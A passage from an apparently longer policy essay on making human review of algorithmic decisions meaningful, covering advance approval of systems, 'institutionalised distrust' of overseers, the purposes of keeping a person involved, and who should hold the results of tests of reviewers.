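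Withdrawing a system may not reduce errors, because the people who take over will make mistakes too. In one study, most judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled. But reviewers who fail to catch a system's errors may still decide well from scratch. The Nottingham readers found more of the cancers their tool had missed when they worked without it. The agency should test its own staff on cases without recommendations, and count the harm from any backlog. Green adds that an agency that rejects an algorithm doesn't have to keep its old process. HMRC, for instance, could ask every claimant once a year to confirm where they live.

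### Approval in advance and permanent distrust

With each of these responses, the agency is still judging its own system. Green would require it to get outside approval before using the system, an approach he calls institutional oversight. The agency first publishes a report that justifies using the algorithm and gives evidence that its staff can oversee it. To get this evidence, developers test how people perform when using the algorithm, starting with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners. If the results are good, the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report and get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

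Under this approach, the officials who buy a system have to defend it and can't just point to the reviewer. But an agency can change its process after approval. Approval based on HMRC's pilot, for example, would have covered a payroll check that the full rollout left out. Green calls for monitoring after adoption, but approval should also lapse if the agency changes the staffing, the caseload or the order of the checks.

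Public approval of a system can also fail to protect the people it affects. Voters may like a harsh system for detecting benefit fraud because they don't expect to be accused. Courts therefore still have a role, which is one of the ideas behind "institutionalised distrust", a proposal by Johann Laux of Oxford University that the EDPS summarises. The proposal draws on the theory that people can trust a democracy because its institutions are built on the assumption that officials may be mistaken or self-interested.

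Laux applies this assumption to the people who oversee AI. Like Green, he wants organisations to justify each system in writing. He would also rotate overseers or limit their terms, have several people make decisions together, give each oversight body narrow powers, and let affected people go to court. He would require organisations to publish the results of tests of their human oversight and disclose whether it is real or only symbolic.

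The two proposals are compatible, but Green concentrates on whether an agency should adopt a system, while most of Laux's principles govern the overseers for as long as the system runs. These principles also have drawbacks. Rotation stops an auditor from becoming too close to a company, but may remove that auditor just as they begin to understand its system. The EDPS also cites a study suggesting that institutionalised distrust may fail where an organisation's norms are biased, since employees who all put the company first will probably agree with each other. Laux says that his principles would not make AI systems free of risk.

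### Other reasons to keep a person involved

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn in *Humans in the Loop* that adding a person can combine the weaknesses of humans and machines. For example, the reviewer may slow the system down but still have to work too fast to consider anyone's circumstances. But the authors also argue that people serve purposes besides correcting errors. An online summary of the article lists acting as a fail-safe in an emergency, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person affected, and being accountable for the result. An employer might use this argument to keep a reviewer who catches no errors.

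A reviewer who misses individual errors might still act as a fail-safe by noticing that the system has started rejecting everybody. This is far from certain, because physicians in the heart-sound experiment still accepted many recommendations when all of them were wrong. An employer can test this by simulating a breakdown and timing how long staff take to stop the system.

*Giving reasons.* A reviewer who would have accepted any recommendation can still write a plausible justification, but it doesn't explain the decision. An agency can expose this by planting recommendations it knows are wrong. If a reviewer confidently justifies one, applicants have little reason to believe the justifications in their own letters. Crootof and colleagues note a debate over how often people's reasons for their own decisions are also rationalisations, so perfect self-knowledge is too high a standard. A fairer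 test is whether different evidence would have changed the reviewer's decision.

*Protecting dignity.* An essay on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, argues that courts and other bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what losing would mean. It cites *Morgan v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held that the person who decides a case must be the one who hears it. A reviewer who never opens the file fails this test, but one who listens carefully and has the power to change the decision may pass even if they catch few errors, particularly if the errors can't be detected from the evidence. A sympathetic official without that power can still explain the decision and help with an appeal, but the agency should not call that a review.

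According to the summary, the reviewer may become a "liability sponge", much like Elish's "moral crumple zone". If the reviewer lacks power or information, their signature only sends complaints to the wrong person. It would be better to hold accountable a named senior official who chose the system and sets the caseload.

A reviewer who catches nothing might still serve as a fail-safe or give someone a fair hearing, but the employer has to show that they do. Crootof and colleagues recommend that policymakers regulate the whole system of people and machines instead of carelessly adding a person to it. A regulator could require each organisation to state its reviewer's purpose and then test whether the reviewer serves it.

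### Who should hold the measurements

Staff and managers behave differently depending on who sees the results.

| Who holds the results | Main advantage | Risk of gaming | Effect on candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Can change caseloads and screens immediately | Managers can plant easy errors or bury bad results | Staff may hide mistakes from the people who decide their pay |
| Outside auditor | Has no savings target to defend | A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one | Staff can speak freely if the auditor keeps their names confidential |
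| Regulator | Can demand data and compare organisations | Fines for low scores reward easy tests | Employers may avoid looking for problems they would have to report |
| Public | Can press for the system's repair or withdrawal | A published score can become a target | People may be identifiable in small offices |

Reviewers, managers, auditors and regulators do not all need the same information. An organisation could divide the measurements roughly as Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. Reviewers would see their own results, and managers would see totals for the office. An outside auditor would choose the planted errors and hold the individual scores. The regulator would receive the totals and the method, and would have the right to inspect the underlying records.

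The public should at least get the catch rate and the false override rate, with the number of cases and margin of error for each, and an account of what the organisation has done about poor results. The auditor can also release planted cases once it has stopped using them.

If a regulator fines every employer that reports a low catch rate, employers will test less often or make the tests easier. It would do better to reserve its heaviest penalties for employers that refuse to test or conceal the results, and to give the others a deadline to improve. The deadline matters because each month of delay harms claimants. If an employer's reviewers still catch almost nothing after the deadline, the regulator should stop accepting their review as a safeguard.
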